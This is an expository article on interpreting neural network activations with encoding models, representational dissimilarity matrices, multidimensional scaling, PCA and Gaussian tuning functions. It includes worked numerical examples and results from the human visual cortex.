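# Encoding models and representational geometry as ways to interpret neural network activations

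## Units, stimuli and the distances between them

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long series of numbers called activations. Researchers can read these numbers, but the numbers alone do not explain what the network has picked up about the input. Encoding models and representational geometry are two ways to approach this problem. An encoding model predicts a single activation from a description of the input. Representational geometry describes which inputs produce similar activations overall. Neuroscientists developed both to interpret brain recordings, and both apply to artificial networks because the data have the same form.

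That form is a table, the activation matrix, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. A stimulus is whatever the researcher presents. A unit is one response channel. In a network it is an artificial neuron or a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across an image). In a brain it is a neuron or a voxel, a block of tissue about two millimetres across in which a scanner tracks blood oxygenation. Here is an invented activation matrix, far smaller than any real one:

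| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| horse | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| bicycle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| lorry | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) point out in *Representational models* that such a table can be read by column, to see how one unit responds to all the stimuli, or by row, to see how all the units respond to one stimulus.

### Reading down the columns

Unit A responds to animals but not to vehicles. Unit B responds more to large things than to small ones. Unit C responds equally to all four stimuli, so it carries no information about them.

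A tuning function is the curve or surface that gives a unit's response at each value of the stimulus description. If the description is size, unit B's tuning function has two known points, 1 for small and 3 for large, and stimuli of intermediate size would fill in the curve. An encoding model predicts a unit's response from the description. Most use a list of features, with one weight for each combination of feature and unit. In matrix form, U = MW, where U holds the predicted responses, M the features of each stimulus and W the weights. Suppose M records whether a stimulus is animate (1 or 0) and whether it is large (1 or 0), along with a constant. Then unit A's response is 4 × animate, and unit B's is 1 + 2 × large. Weights worked out from the dog, the horse and the bicycle alone would correctly predict responses of 0, 3 and 2 to the lorry.

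A model should be judged by how well it predicts left-out data, because a model with many weights can fit chance patterns in the data used to set them. The result also depends on which data the researcher leaves out. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, distinguish between predicting new measurements of responses to the same stimuli, responses to new stimuli from the same population, and responses to stimuli from a different population. A model that predicts responses to new photographs of animals may still fail on drawings of them.

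Brain measurements contain noise, which limits how well any model can predict them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. If a voxel's true responses to a set of images have a variance of 3 and noise adds a variance of 1, even a perfect model explains only 75 per cent of the total variance, so the ceiling is 75 per cent. A network with fixed weights and no random step gives identical activations every time it receives the same input, so its ceiling is 100 per cent and noise cannot explain a poor fit. Predicting a second measurement of the same stimulus doesn't test a model of the network, because that measurement is identical to the first. The ceiling falls below 100 per cent when researchers compare the network with brain scans or human judgements, which are noisy.

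### The population receptive field

The method that later sections apply to networks comes directly from an encoding model in vision science, which builds on the idea of a receptive field. Wandell and Winawer (2015), in *Computational neuroimaging and population receptive fields*, trace the term to the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who used it for the region of skin where a touch could set off a scratch reflex. Vision scientists later used it for the region of the retina that light must reach to make a given nerve fibre respond. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so its corresponding region is called a population receptive field (pRF).

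Earlier brain-mapping experiments showed people rings and wedges at various places on a screen and recorded, for each voxel, the one position that produced the largest response. Dumoulin and Wandell (2008), in *Population receptive field estimates in human visual cortex*, fitted a model that yields the size of the responsive region as well as its position. The model reduces each image to a mask, with a 1 wherever there is a pattern and a 0 wherever the screen is blank. It describes the voxel by a round Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill over the visual field, with a centre and a spread in degrees of visual angle. To predict the response, it multiplies the mask by the Gaussian point by point and adds up the result. With the addition of a baseline and a gain, *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* gives the formula as:

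r(t) = C₀ + C₁ ∫∫ exp(−[(x − μₓ)² + (y − μᵧ)²] / 2σ²) · I(x, y, t) dx dy

Here, I is the mask at time t, μₓ and μᵧ locate the centre of the hill, σ is its spread, C₀ is the baseline and C₁ the gain. If a bar sweeps across the screen from left to right, and a voxel's centre lies five degrees to the right of where the person is looking, the predicted response rises as the bar approaches that point and falls after it passes. A larger σ makes the rise and fall more gradual. Fitting means finding the values that bring the predicted and measured responses closest together. In a programming tutorial from Stanford University, this is done by testing a grid of candidate values and then refining the fit with a search algorithm.

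Researchers had good reason to trust the model, because Dumoulin and Wandell found that its estimates of receptive field size in the first three visual areas of the human cortex agreed well with electrode measurements at corresponding places in monkeys. This comparison is possible because the parameters are in degrees of visual angle, whichever instrument is used. Wandell and Winawer report that receptive fields grow with distance from the centre of gaze and are smallest in V1, the first visual area. *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* (Brewer and Barton, 2023) describes how neurons with similar preferences often cluster together, and how preferences in visual cortex change smoothly from place to place. One compact hill can therefore represent a whole voxel of neurons.

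All of this depends on the experimenters' decision, before they collected any data, to use position as the stimulus variable. The mask discards everything else, so the model predicts exactly the same response to a face and a chequerboard with the same outline in the same place. Later versions of the model include some properties of the pattern, but someone still has to specify them.

Choosing axes is easy when the stimulus is a position, because two numbers describe it and an experimenter can set both at will. It is harder for natural photographs. A dog and a horse differ in size, colour, outline, texture and what they usually appear with, and there is no obvious way to decide which two or three of these should be the axes. Sentences are harder still, because they vary in topic, length, tense, politeness and much else, and few of these have a natural unit of measurement. Neuroscientists do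 choose features for such stimuli. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte mention edge-like filters for images and abstract semantic dimensions for meaning. But an encoding model built on chosen features can describe a unit only in terms of those features.

### Reading along the rows

The rows offer a way around the problem. In the small table, the patterns for dog and horse differ only in unit B, by 2. Dog and bicycle differ only in unit A, by 4. Dog and lorry differ in both, and the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their rows is the square root of 4² + 2², or about 4.5. A table of the distances for every pair of stimuli is a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM):

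| | dog | horse | bicycle | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| horse | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 |
| bicycle | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| lorry | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The representational geometry is the arrangement of stimuli that these distances define. Here it is a rectangle, four long and two wide, with a stimulus at each corner. The geometry captures more than whether two groups can be told apart. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, illustrate this with hypothetical arrangements of the same items. In some, a category collapses to a single point, and in others every member stays distinct. In both cases, a simple boundary separates the two categories.

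The rectangle drawn on paper is a similarity space, a map with few dimensions in which distance represents dissimilarity. Drawing it requires no information about animals or size. The long side separates animals from vehicles and the short side separates small things from large, but a person adds those labels afterwards by looking at the map. With thousands of units, the distances rarely fit a flat map exactly, so researchers use multidimensional scaling (MDS), which finds coordinates whose distances approximate those in the RDM. Psychologists have long used MDS on people's judgements of similarity, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*.

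RDMs also make it possible to compare two systems. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) uses them to test computational models against brain data without matching individual model units to voxels. A network layer with a thousand units and a brain region with three hundred voxels both yield a four-by-four RDM for the four stimuli above, and each entry refers to the same pair of stimuli in both RDMs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two systems by correlating those entries.

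Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) applied the method to monkeys and humans in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*. They showed 92 images of isolated objects to two monkeys and four people, and measured responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. They used electrode recordings from 674 neurons in the monkeys and 316 voxels in each person. The method did not require a correspondence between monkey neurons and human voxels, and none was available. For each species, they measured the dissimilarity of every pair of images as one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. The two sets of 4,186 dissimilarities correlated at 0.49. When the researchers shuffled the image labels 10,000 times, a correlation that high was extremely rare (p < 0.0001).

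MDS maps for both species separated animate from inanimate objects, with faces and bodies in different regions of the animate part, although neither the experiment nor the analysis had grouped the images beforehand. The two species' dissimilarities also correlated within these categories, at 0.51 among animate objects but only 0.20 among inanimate ones. The researchers found no correlation among the 12 human faces. The flat maps lost a good deal of the geometry, as their distances correlated with the full dissimilarities at 0.67 for the monkeys and 0.78 for the people.

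Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance also compare two systems. For each system, CKA subtracts each unit's mean response and makes a table of the inner products between responses to each pair of stimuli. It then scores how closely the two tables match, ignoring differences in overall scale. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one system's patterns to fit the other's as closely as possible.

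### What encoding models and RSA share

RSA doesn't require choosing a stimulus variable in advance, but it gives no information about single units, because a squared distance is a sum over units. A difference of 4 in one unit contributes 16, and so do differences of 2 in four units. The RDM is therefore the same whether one unit carries the distinction between animals and vehicles or four units share it. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte accept this loss because a later stage of processing with access to every unit could extract the same information in both cases. They acknowledge that the information's location does matter if the later stage receives input from only some of the units.

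Their paper also shows that encoding models and RSA are more closely related than they appear, because both depend on the table of inner products between rows, G = UUᵀ/P, where P is the number of units. The squared distance between stimuli i and k, divided by P, is Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ. In the example, before dividing by P, the inner product of dog with itself is 21, of horse with itself 29, and of dog with horse 23. The formula gives 21 − 46 + 29 = 4, the square of the distance in the RDM.

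An encoding model makes a definite prediction about G only if it includes an assumption about how large its weights are likely to be. In practice, this assumption is a penalty on large weights. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte argue that the penalty is part of the hypothesis, although many researchers regard it as a technical aid to fitting. Simulations by Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte support their argument. In one, they generated artificial brain data from the responses of a seven-layer image-recognition network to 96 pictures, then tried to identify which layer had produced each data set. Without a penalty, encoding models identified the layer best with only five features per layer. Their accuracy fell to chance as the number of features approached the number of pictures, because every model could then fit any data. With a penalty, accuracy rose as features were added.

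Their analysis implies that an encoding model's good fit does not show that the network uses the particular features the researcher chose, because infinitely many other feature lists give the same predictions. For instance, replacing "animate" and "large" in the example with their sum and their difference changes the formula for unit B's response from 1 + 2 × large to 1 + sum − difference, but every prediction stays the same.

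The two readings complement each other. The rows supply coordinates for stimuli that have no obvious ones, and the columns supply responses that a researcher can fit over those coordinates, much as Dumoulin and Wandell fitted a Gaussian over the visual field. A representational tuning model does exactly this. Applied to a network, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of stimuli, run them through the network and record the activation matrix.
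2. Compute the distance between every pair of rows to obtain the RDM.
3. Use MDS or a related method to place the stimuli in a similarity space.
4. Look for properties of the stimuli that change along the axes of the space.
5. Fit a tuning function over the space for each unit, and test it on stimuli left out of the fit.
6. Alter the activations to find out whether the network's output depends on the structure in the map.

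The question behind all six steps is the one a table of raw numbers leaves open: what do the network's activations encode?

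## Building the similarity space from activations

To build a similarity space from activations, researchers choose which layer and input position to record, how to scale the units, how to measure distance and how many dimensions to keep. Different choices can produce different spaces for the same network.

### The layer and the position

A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own units, activation matrix and map. The layer to record depends on the question. Late layers are useful for studying what information is available just before the network produces its output, and early layers for studying the first steps from raw pixels or words. Recording every layer takes little more work than recording one, so a researcher may be tempted to report only the layer with the tidiest map. Choosing the layer with one set of stimuli and drawing the final map with another avoids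 this selection bias.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation pattern, or hidden state, at each one. In GPT-2 and similar models, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. When such a model processes "the bank was steep and muddy", the hidden state at "bank" can't reflect the later words that show it is a riverbank, but the one at "muddy" can. A researcher who wants one row per sentence can use the final token's hidden state or average the hidden states of all the tokens. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) instead gives each token from its Wikipedia passages its own row, so the resulting map shows words in context rather than whole passages.

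Image networks raise a similar problem because each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. If the researcher keeps the whole grid, a photograph of a dog on the left may be far in the similarity space from the same photograph with the dog on the right. Averaging over the grid brings the two together but loses almost all information about where things are.

### The scale of the units and the measure of distance

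In the table of responses to a dog, a horse, a bicycle and a lorry, the Euclidean distances formed a rectangle 4 long (animal or vehicle, from unit A) and 2 wide (small or large, from unit B). If unit B's outputs were ten times larger, the rectangle would be 20 by 4 and size would become its main axis, although the units would still distinguish the same things.

One remedy is to divide each unit's responses by their standard deviation across the stimuli. In the example, this turns the rectangle into a square with no main axis. Unit C never varies, so the researcher has to drop it. But a nearly silent unit then counts as much as a very active one. One reason to leave the responses unscaled is that the next layer receives the raw values. However, that layer multiplies them by its own weights, so a large output doesn't necessarily have a large effect. It helps to draw the map both ways and be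 wary of any feature that appears in only one.

The choice of distance measure determines whether the strength of a response matters. Correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across units, compares the patterns' shape and ignores their strength. The patterns (10, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their correlation distance is 0. The patterns (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0) are only 0.14 apart in Euclidean distance, but their correlation distance is 1.5. Two stimuli that barely activate a layer can therefore end up far apart in a space built from correlation distances.

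Part of the case for correlation distance comes from brain imaging and doesn't apply to neural networks. Each voxel pools many neurons, which exaggerates differences in overall activity, and correlation distance corrects for this by subtracting each pattern's mean. Network units don't need this correction because researchers can read them individually. Euclidean distance is the simpler default for a network, unless there is reason to think activation strength is irrelevant.

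A researcher can also transform the distances before using them. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, set every distance below a lower threshold to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold to 1, and scale those in between linearly. They argue that very small distances mostly reflect measurement noise, and that once two stimuli are perfectly distinguishable, moving them further apart makes them no easier to tell apart. In their tests on brain scans and simulated recordings from networks, the transformed distances were robust to noise and to differences between individuals, and still identified the right brain region or network layer. The argument about noise applies little to a network with fixed weights. Flattening the large distances can also distort a map made from them by bending a straight line into a curve, as the section on horseshoes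 below explains.

### Classical multidimensional scaling

With the distances in hand, the standard way to obtain coordinates is classical MDS. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the procedure, which rests on a result of 1935 by the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg. For n stimuli:

1. Square every distance, to get a table D₂.
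2. Double-centre the table: from each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. In matrix form, S = −½HD₂H, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one per stimulus, that S only rescales: Sv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue.
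4. Give each eigenvector a length of one, then multiply it by √λ. The results are the axes of the map, in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

The second step recovers the inner products sᵢⱼ, which are the entries of S, from the squared distances, which equal sᵢᵢ + sⱼⱼ − 2sᵢⱼ. Double-centring removes sᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and sⱼⱼ, which is constant down each column. Multiplying by −½ then turns −2sᵢⱼ into sᵢⱼ.

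The four stimuli of the small table show the procedure at work. Call the dog A, the bicycle B, the horse C and the lorry D. Then AB = CD = 4, AC = BD = 2 and AD = BC = √20. The squared distances are 16, 4 and 20. Every row of D₂ contains 0, 16, 4 and 20 in some order, so every row mean and column mean is 10, and so is the overall mean. Each entry of S is therefore −½ times the squared distance minus 10:

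| | A (dog) | B (bicycle) | C (horse) | D (lorry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 5 | −3 | 3 | −5 |
| B (bicycle) | −3 | 5 | −5 | 3 |
| C (horse) | 3 | −5 | 5 | −3 |
| D (lorry) | −5 | 3 | −3 | 5 |

One eigenvector is (−½, ½, −½, ½). Multiplying the first row of S by it gives −2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −8, which is 16 times the first entry, −½. The other rows work the same way, so the eigenvalue is 16. A second eigenvector, (−½, −½, ½, ½), has an eigenvalue of 4, and the other two eigenvalues are zero. Multiplying the first eigenvector by √16 and the second by √4 gives the coordinates A(−2, −1), B(2, −1), C(−2, 1) and D(2, 1), which reproduce all six distances exactly. The eigenvalues add up to 20, so the first axis, which separates animals from vehicles, accounts for 16/20, or 80 per cent, of the variation.

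The animals are on the left only because of an arbitrary choice of sign. *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Multidimensional Scaling* (2018) points out that the solution is unique only up to an orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or a reflection. Requiring non-negative coordinates or fitting the axes to labels restricts this freedom.

### The link to principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) works directly on the activations. It finds the direction along which they vary most across stimuli, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) gives the same coordinates when it uses Euclidean distances between the activations.

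To see why, let U be the activation matrix after subtracting each unit's mean. Then S = UUᵀ, while PCA uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, UᵀU/n. If UUᵀv = λv, multiplying by Uᵀ gives UᵀU(Uᵀv) = λ(Uᵀv). So Uᵀv is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its length is √λ. Projecting the stimuli onto that direction gives UUᵀv/√λ = √λv, which is the MDS axis. *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes* (2025) contains a version of this proof. In the example, the centred responses of units A and B have sums of squares of 16 and 4, which are the two eigenvalues found above.

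A researcher using Euclidean distance can run PCA directly on a network's activations instead of computing distances first. PCA also shows how much each unit contributes to each axis. MDS remains useful for other distance measures and for human similarity judgements, where there are no activations to start from.

If each pattern is centered on its mean and scaled to unit length, the inner product of two patterns is their correlation r, and their squared Euclidean distance is 2(1 − r). Correlation distance, 1 − r, is therefore half a squared distance. Classical MDS squares its input distances, so entering 1 − r directly means squaring twice. For example, suppose patterns P and Q have a correlation of 0.5, as do Q and R, while P and R have a correlation of −0.5. The correct distances, √(2(1 − r)), are 1, 1 and 1.73, which form a triangle. The raw values of 1 − r are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which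 cannot form a triangle because the longest side exceeds the sum of the other two. Classical MDS then gives a negative eigenvalue, which means that no real coordinates can reproduce these values as distances.

The remedy is to enter √(2(1 − r)), or to replace the squared distance with 1 − r, which shrinks the map without changing its shape. Part of the confusion comes from differing conventions. *A Unifying Probabilistic Perspective for Spectral Dimensionality Reduction* (2010), for instance, defines dissimilarity as a squared distance and double-centres it directly. Anyone using a software package should therefore check which form it expects.

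"MDS" can also refer to non-classical methods. *Generalized Biplots for Multidimensional Scaled Projections* (2017) warns that many people expect MDS to match PCA whenever the distances are Euclidean, but this holds for classical MDS and not for MDS in general. Other versions move the points step by step to reduce stress, a measure of the mismatch between the map's distances and the original dissimilarities. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013), in *Examining Similarity Structure*, describe a non-metric version that tries to preserve only the rank order of the dissimilarities. This suits human ratings, whose intervals may mean little. Activations are exact numbers, so there is less reason to discard the intervals.

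### Placing a new stimulus

Testing a model on left-out stimuli requires a way to put them on a map that already exists. Trosset, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data*, review the available formulas. In one of them, the new stimulus's coordinate on axis k is

yₖ = (1/2λₖ) Σᵢ xᵢₖ(mᵢ − aᵢ)

Here xᵢₖ is the coordinate of original stimulus i on that axis, aᵢ is its squared distance from the new stimulus, and mᵢ is its mean squared distance from all the original stimuli, itself included.

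Suppose a motorcycle evokes responses of 0, 2 and 2 in the three units. Its squared distances from A, B, C and D are 17, 1, 17 and 1. Every mᵢ is 10, so the differences mᵢ − aᵢ are −7, 9, −7 and 9. On the first axis the sum is 14 + 18 + 14 + 18 = 64, and dividing by 2 × 16 gives 2. On the second axis the sum is 7 − 9 − 7 + 9 = 0, so the coordinate is 0. The motorcycle belongs at (2, 0), midway between the bicycle and the lorry.

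Suppose the motorcycle also raises unit C from 2 to 5, which none of the original four stimuli did. All four squared distances grow by 9, to 26, 10, 26 and 10. The formula still gives (2, 0), because the coordinates on each axis sum to zero and a constant added to every aᵢ cancels out. The map therefore cannot represent this difference between the motorcycle and the other stimuli. A researcher can detect the difference by comparing the measured squared distances with those on the map. Here, 26 − 17 leaves 9 unexplained.

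Trosset and colleagues call this approach projection and contrast it with restricted reconstruction, which keeps the distances between the original points but lets the axes rotate towards the new point. In their example, the original points are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the new one is (0, 9), and the map has one dimension. Projection places the new point at 0, between the others. Restricted reconstruction places it at about 9 or −9, which better shows how unusual it is. They consider neither method superior in general. Projection is better for testing a tuning function because the function is defined on the original axes. The leftover distance should be reported with the result, because a poor prediction for a stimulus far off the map is weak evidence about the tuning function.

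### How many dimensions to keep

If the distances between n stimuli are Euclidean, the stimuli always fit perfectly in n − 1 dimensions or fewer, so a perfect fit with that many dimensions is uninformative. Four stimuli, for example, never need more than three. According to Shinkareva and colleagues, no statistical test determines the correct number of dimensions. Researchers usually plot the fit against the number of dimensions, look for a bend after which extra dimensions barely improve the fit, and consider whether they can interpret the axes.

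A course chapter from SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, lists more formal rules for choosing how many axes to keep. Parallel analysis shuffles each unit's responses among the stimuli, recomputes the eigenvalues and keeps only the axes whose original eigenvalues are larger than the shuffled ones. The broken-stick rule keeps an axis if its share of the variation is larger than expected from a random division. Cross-validated reconstruction hides part of the data and keeps the number of axes that best predicts the hidden part.

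These rules can mislead when the data contain no noise. Breaking a stick at random into three pieces, one for each possible axis in the four-stimulus example, gives average shares of 61, 28 and 11 per cent from longest to shortest. The animal axis passes because its 80 per cent exceeds 61. The size axis fails because its 20 per cent is below 28, even though unit B distinguishes large from small perfectly. A weak axis in a brain scan may well be noise, but in a network it is a real difference between activations, and whether it matters depends on the purpose of the analysis.

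Leaving axes out of the map can shorten Euclidean distances but never lengthen them, because a squared Euclidean distance is a sum of squared differences along each axis. Stimuli that are far apart on the map therefore do differ, but nearby stimuli may also differ greatly along an omitted axis. With only the animal axis, for example, the dog and the horse would land on the same point. If the dissimilarities are not Euclidean, some eigenvalues may be negative, and omitting their axes makes distances too long. Mardia and Riley (2021) work through an example of the distortion with both positive and negative eigenvalues in *The Classical Multidimensional Scaling Revisited*.

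How much a flat map loses depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. Mabrok estimated this number for six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer. The first method, TWO-NN, divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. The average logarithm of this ratio is 1/k in k dimensions, so the two distances are nearly equal when there are many dimensions. For example, an average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20 dimensions, with the second neighbour about 5 per cent further away than the first.

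In all six models, the estimated number of dimensions peaked in the middle layers and then fell towards the end. The peaks were between 19 and 22 dimensions, although the layers had between 768 and 2,048 units. A second method, which uses more neighbours, gave peaks of 23 to 30 dimensions, and 11 to 17 in the final layer. The two methods differ by 4 to 8 dimensions at the peak, and 1,800 points are a small sample for a space with 20 dimensions. The models are also far smaller than today's leading systems, so the exact values may not apply to them.

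Even so, both estimates are far above two. If the variation were spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a two-dimensional map would show a tenth of it. The map could show even less, because the estimates count the directions in which a point's neighbours lie, and a curved surface can need many more straight axes than that. It could show more for a narrow set of stimuli, such as photographs of dogs, which may vary in fewer ways than Wikipedia text does.

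### Horseshoes

A curve is the simplest case in which there are more axes than things that vary. If three units switch on one after another as an object gets larger, four objects of increasing size can produce the patterns (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Only size varies, but the distance between the smallest and largest objects is √3, or about 1.73, while the three steps between them add up to 3. Classical MDS places the objects in a U, at (−0.85, 0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (0.35, −0.35) and (0.85, 0.35). The first axis accounts for 68 per cent of the variation and the second for 20 per cent.

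Statisticians call this shape a horseshoe. Diaconis and colleagues found it in the votes of 401 members of the United States House of Representatives on 669 motions in 2005. They measured the distance d between two members by how often they disagreed, and converted it to 1 − e⁻ᵈ, which levels off as d grows. The three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain them, they analysed imaginary members spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1. For a member at position x, the first axis is approximately sin(3.67(x − ½)) and the second cos(6.39(x − ½)), before scaling. The first axis orders the members from one end to the other, and the second separates both ends from the middle. If the method had been given the exact distances along the line instead, it would have returned the line.

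The same thing can happen in a network whenever distances stop growing in proportion to the underlying difference. Units that respond only within a narrow range have this effect, because any two stimuli that share no active units are about equally far apart. The curve is then a real feature of the activations, but it is a mistake to interpret its second axis as a second property. On a map of animals ordered by size, for example, mice and elephants would score high on the vertical axis and dogs would score low. Someone could probably find a name for that axis, even though it reflects only size.

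A more reliable test than fitting a parabola is to sort the stimuli along the curve and check whether distances from the stimulus at one end rise steadily. The tips of a horseshoe can curl inwards, so that one horizontal position corresponds to two points, which a parabola cannot fit. For the House members, the distances did rise steadily, and the order largely matched ratings of how liberal each member was, with some exceptions. The Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht had the same rating of 15 per cent but ranked 248th and 373rd on the map. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the twenty votes behind the rating, but never on the same vote. A single gradient therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the map.

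### Waves from smooth noise

Curves can also appear when the activations contain no signal. Suppose a researcher records several hundred units over the frames of a video, and each unit's response drifts slowly at random, so that neighbouring frames get similar values. If the researcher runs PCA on these data, the first component resembles half a wave across the video, the second resembles a full wave, and so on. Plotted against each other, the first two form a smooth arc that is easy to mistake for a path through a meaningful space.

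This happens because the covariance between frames in such data depends only on how far apart the frames are, and the eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves, or nearly so. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid, and connects the eigenvalues to the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each wavelength the data contain. Slowly drifting noise consists mostly of long waves, so the first principal components are long waves. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work on such phantom oscillations, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA picks out particular statistical features of the data, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

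A real signal can produce extra components too. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all have the same bell-shaped response z(t), each shifted by a small time τ. The shifts add a second component that merely traces the slope of the curve, z′, because each response is approximately z(t) + τz′(t). The supplement to *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* contains a simulation of this kind, in which the first two components form a horseshoe. The same algebra applies when t is not time, so units with identical tuning functions centred at slightly different points along any gradient would have the same effect.

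Slow drift is mainly a problem when the rows of the activation matrix form a sequence, as with video frames, consecutive tokens or successive stages of training. Unordered photographs don't have this problem, although they can still form a horseshoe. Parallel analysis doesn't guard against drift, because shuffling the rows destroys the smoothness, and almost any slow wave will explain more variance than the components of the shuffled data.

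A fairer comparison keeps each response smooth over time but disrupts the relationships between neurons' responses. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron but left the time course of every response intact. The components still traced curves, so the curves did not depend on how different neurons' responses to particular conditions were related. For a network, one could shift each unit's sequence of responses by a different random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning. If the shifted data produce the same arcs, there is no reason to attribute them to the content of the stimuli.

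## Fitting a tuning function to each unit

Each stimulus has a position in a similarity space, so a researcher can plot a unit's response to it as a height above that position. A representational tuning model describes these heights as one smooth hill. The hill's position shows which stimuli the unit responds to most, and its width shows how selective the unit is.

### The Gaussian

The model is Dumoulin and Wandell's population receptive field with the similarity space in place of the visual field. For a stimulus at position x on the map, the predicted response is

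r(x) = b + a · exp(−‖x − μ‖² / 2σ²)

As before, μ is the centre of the hill, σ is its width, and ‖x − μ‖ is the stimulus's distance from the centre. The gain a is the height of the hill, and the offset b is the response far away from it. On a two-dimensional map the centre has two coordinates, so each unit has five parameters.

Soto and Ashby (2023), in *Encoding Models in Neuroimaging*, give the same function, without the offset, for stimuli that vary along many dimensions. They recommend it partly because so little is known about tuning in the higher visual areas. Years of recordings in V1 support a specific model built from edge-like filters, but there is no such model for later areas, where a generic hill-shaped function may be more appropriate. The Gaussian is therefore a convenient default, but a researcher still has to show that it suits the units being studied.

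The map of the dog, horse, bicycle and lorry shows how the formula works. Suppose a unit in the network's next layer has its centre on the lorry, a width of 2, a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. Since 2σ² is 8, its response to each stimulus is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance from the lorry:

| | Position | Squared distance from the lorry | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| lorry | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |
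| bicycle | (2, −1) | 4 | 0.61 |
| horse | (−2, 1) | 16 | 0.14 |
| dog | (−2, −1) | 20 | 0.08 |

The unit responds most strongly to large vehicles, fairly well to small ones and hardly at all to animals. The model also predicts the unit's response to the motorcycle, which belongs at (2, 0). The motorcycle's squared distance from the lorry is 1, so the predicted response is exp(−1/8), or 0.88.

### Finding the best fit and scoring it

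In practice the researcher knows the responses and has to find the parameters. For each centre and width, the Gaussian assigns one number to each stimulus, and regressing the responses on those numbers with ordinary linear regression gives the best gain and offset. If the unit's raw outputs were 3.00 for the lorry, 2.21 for the bicycle, 1.27 for the horse and 1.16 for the dog, a centre on the lorry and a width of 2 would give a gain of 2 and an offset of 1, with no error. A grid search like the one used for population receptive fields therefore only has to cover the centre and the width. Starting from a grid helps because a search from a single poor guess can get stuck on a mediocre fit.

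Four stimuli are too few to determine five parameters. A Gaussian centred at (4, 2), with a width of about 2.83 and a gain of 1.37, produces exactly the same responses as the one centred on the lorry. Its peak lies beyond the edge of the map, so it describes a unit whose response keeps rising towards larger and more vehicle-like things, with no preferred stimulus among the four. The two Gaussians predict different responses to the motorcycle, 0.88 and 0.83. Thousands of stimuli remove most of this ambiguity, but it can persist for any unit whose fitted centre has few stimuli around it. A researcher should be cautious about calling such a centre the unit's preferred stimulus.

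The usual score is the share of variance explained in data that played no part in the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r is a measured response, r̂ the prediction and r̄ the mean of the measured responses. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For example, if the responses are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 3, 2 and 1 score −3. A least-squares fit can score below 0 on left-out data but not on its own training data, where setting the gain to zero and predicting the mean would already score 0.

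### Results from the human visual cortex

Bergey, Martín-Roldán Cervantes and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Representational tuning models* and tested it on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans. Eight people each saw between 7,000 and 10,000 photographs, up to three times each. The researchers analysed 12 visual field maps, which are small regions of cortex that each represent the visual image once. The early maps are V1, V2 and V3. The later ones lie along the side of the brain (LO-1, LO-2, TO-1 and TO-2) and its underside (hV4, VO-1, VO-2, PHC-1 and PHC-2).

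For each region, they averaged the responses to each photograph over every presentation except the last. They computed correlation distances between photographs from these averages and used classical MDS to turn the distances into a two-dimensional map. They then fitted a circular Gaussian to each voxel and used it to predict the voxel's response to the final presentation of the same photographs. They don't specify a gain, an offset or a search procedure in their short paper, so the formula above follows the convention for population receptive fields.

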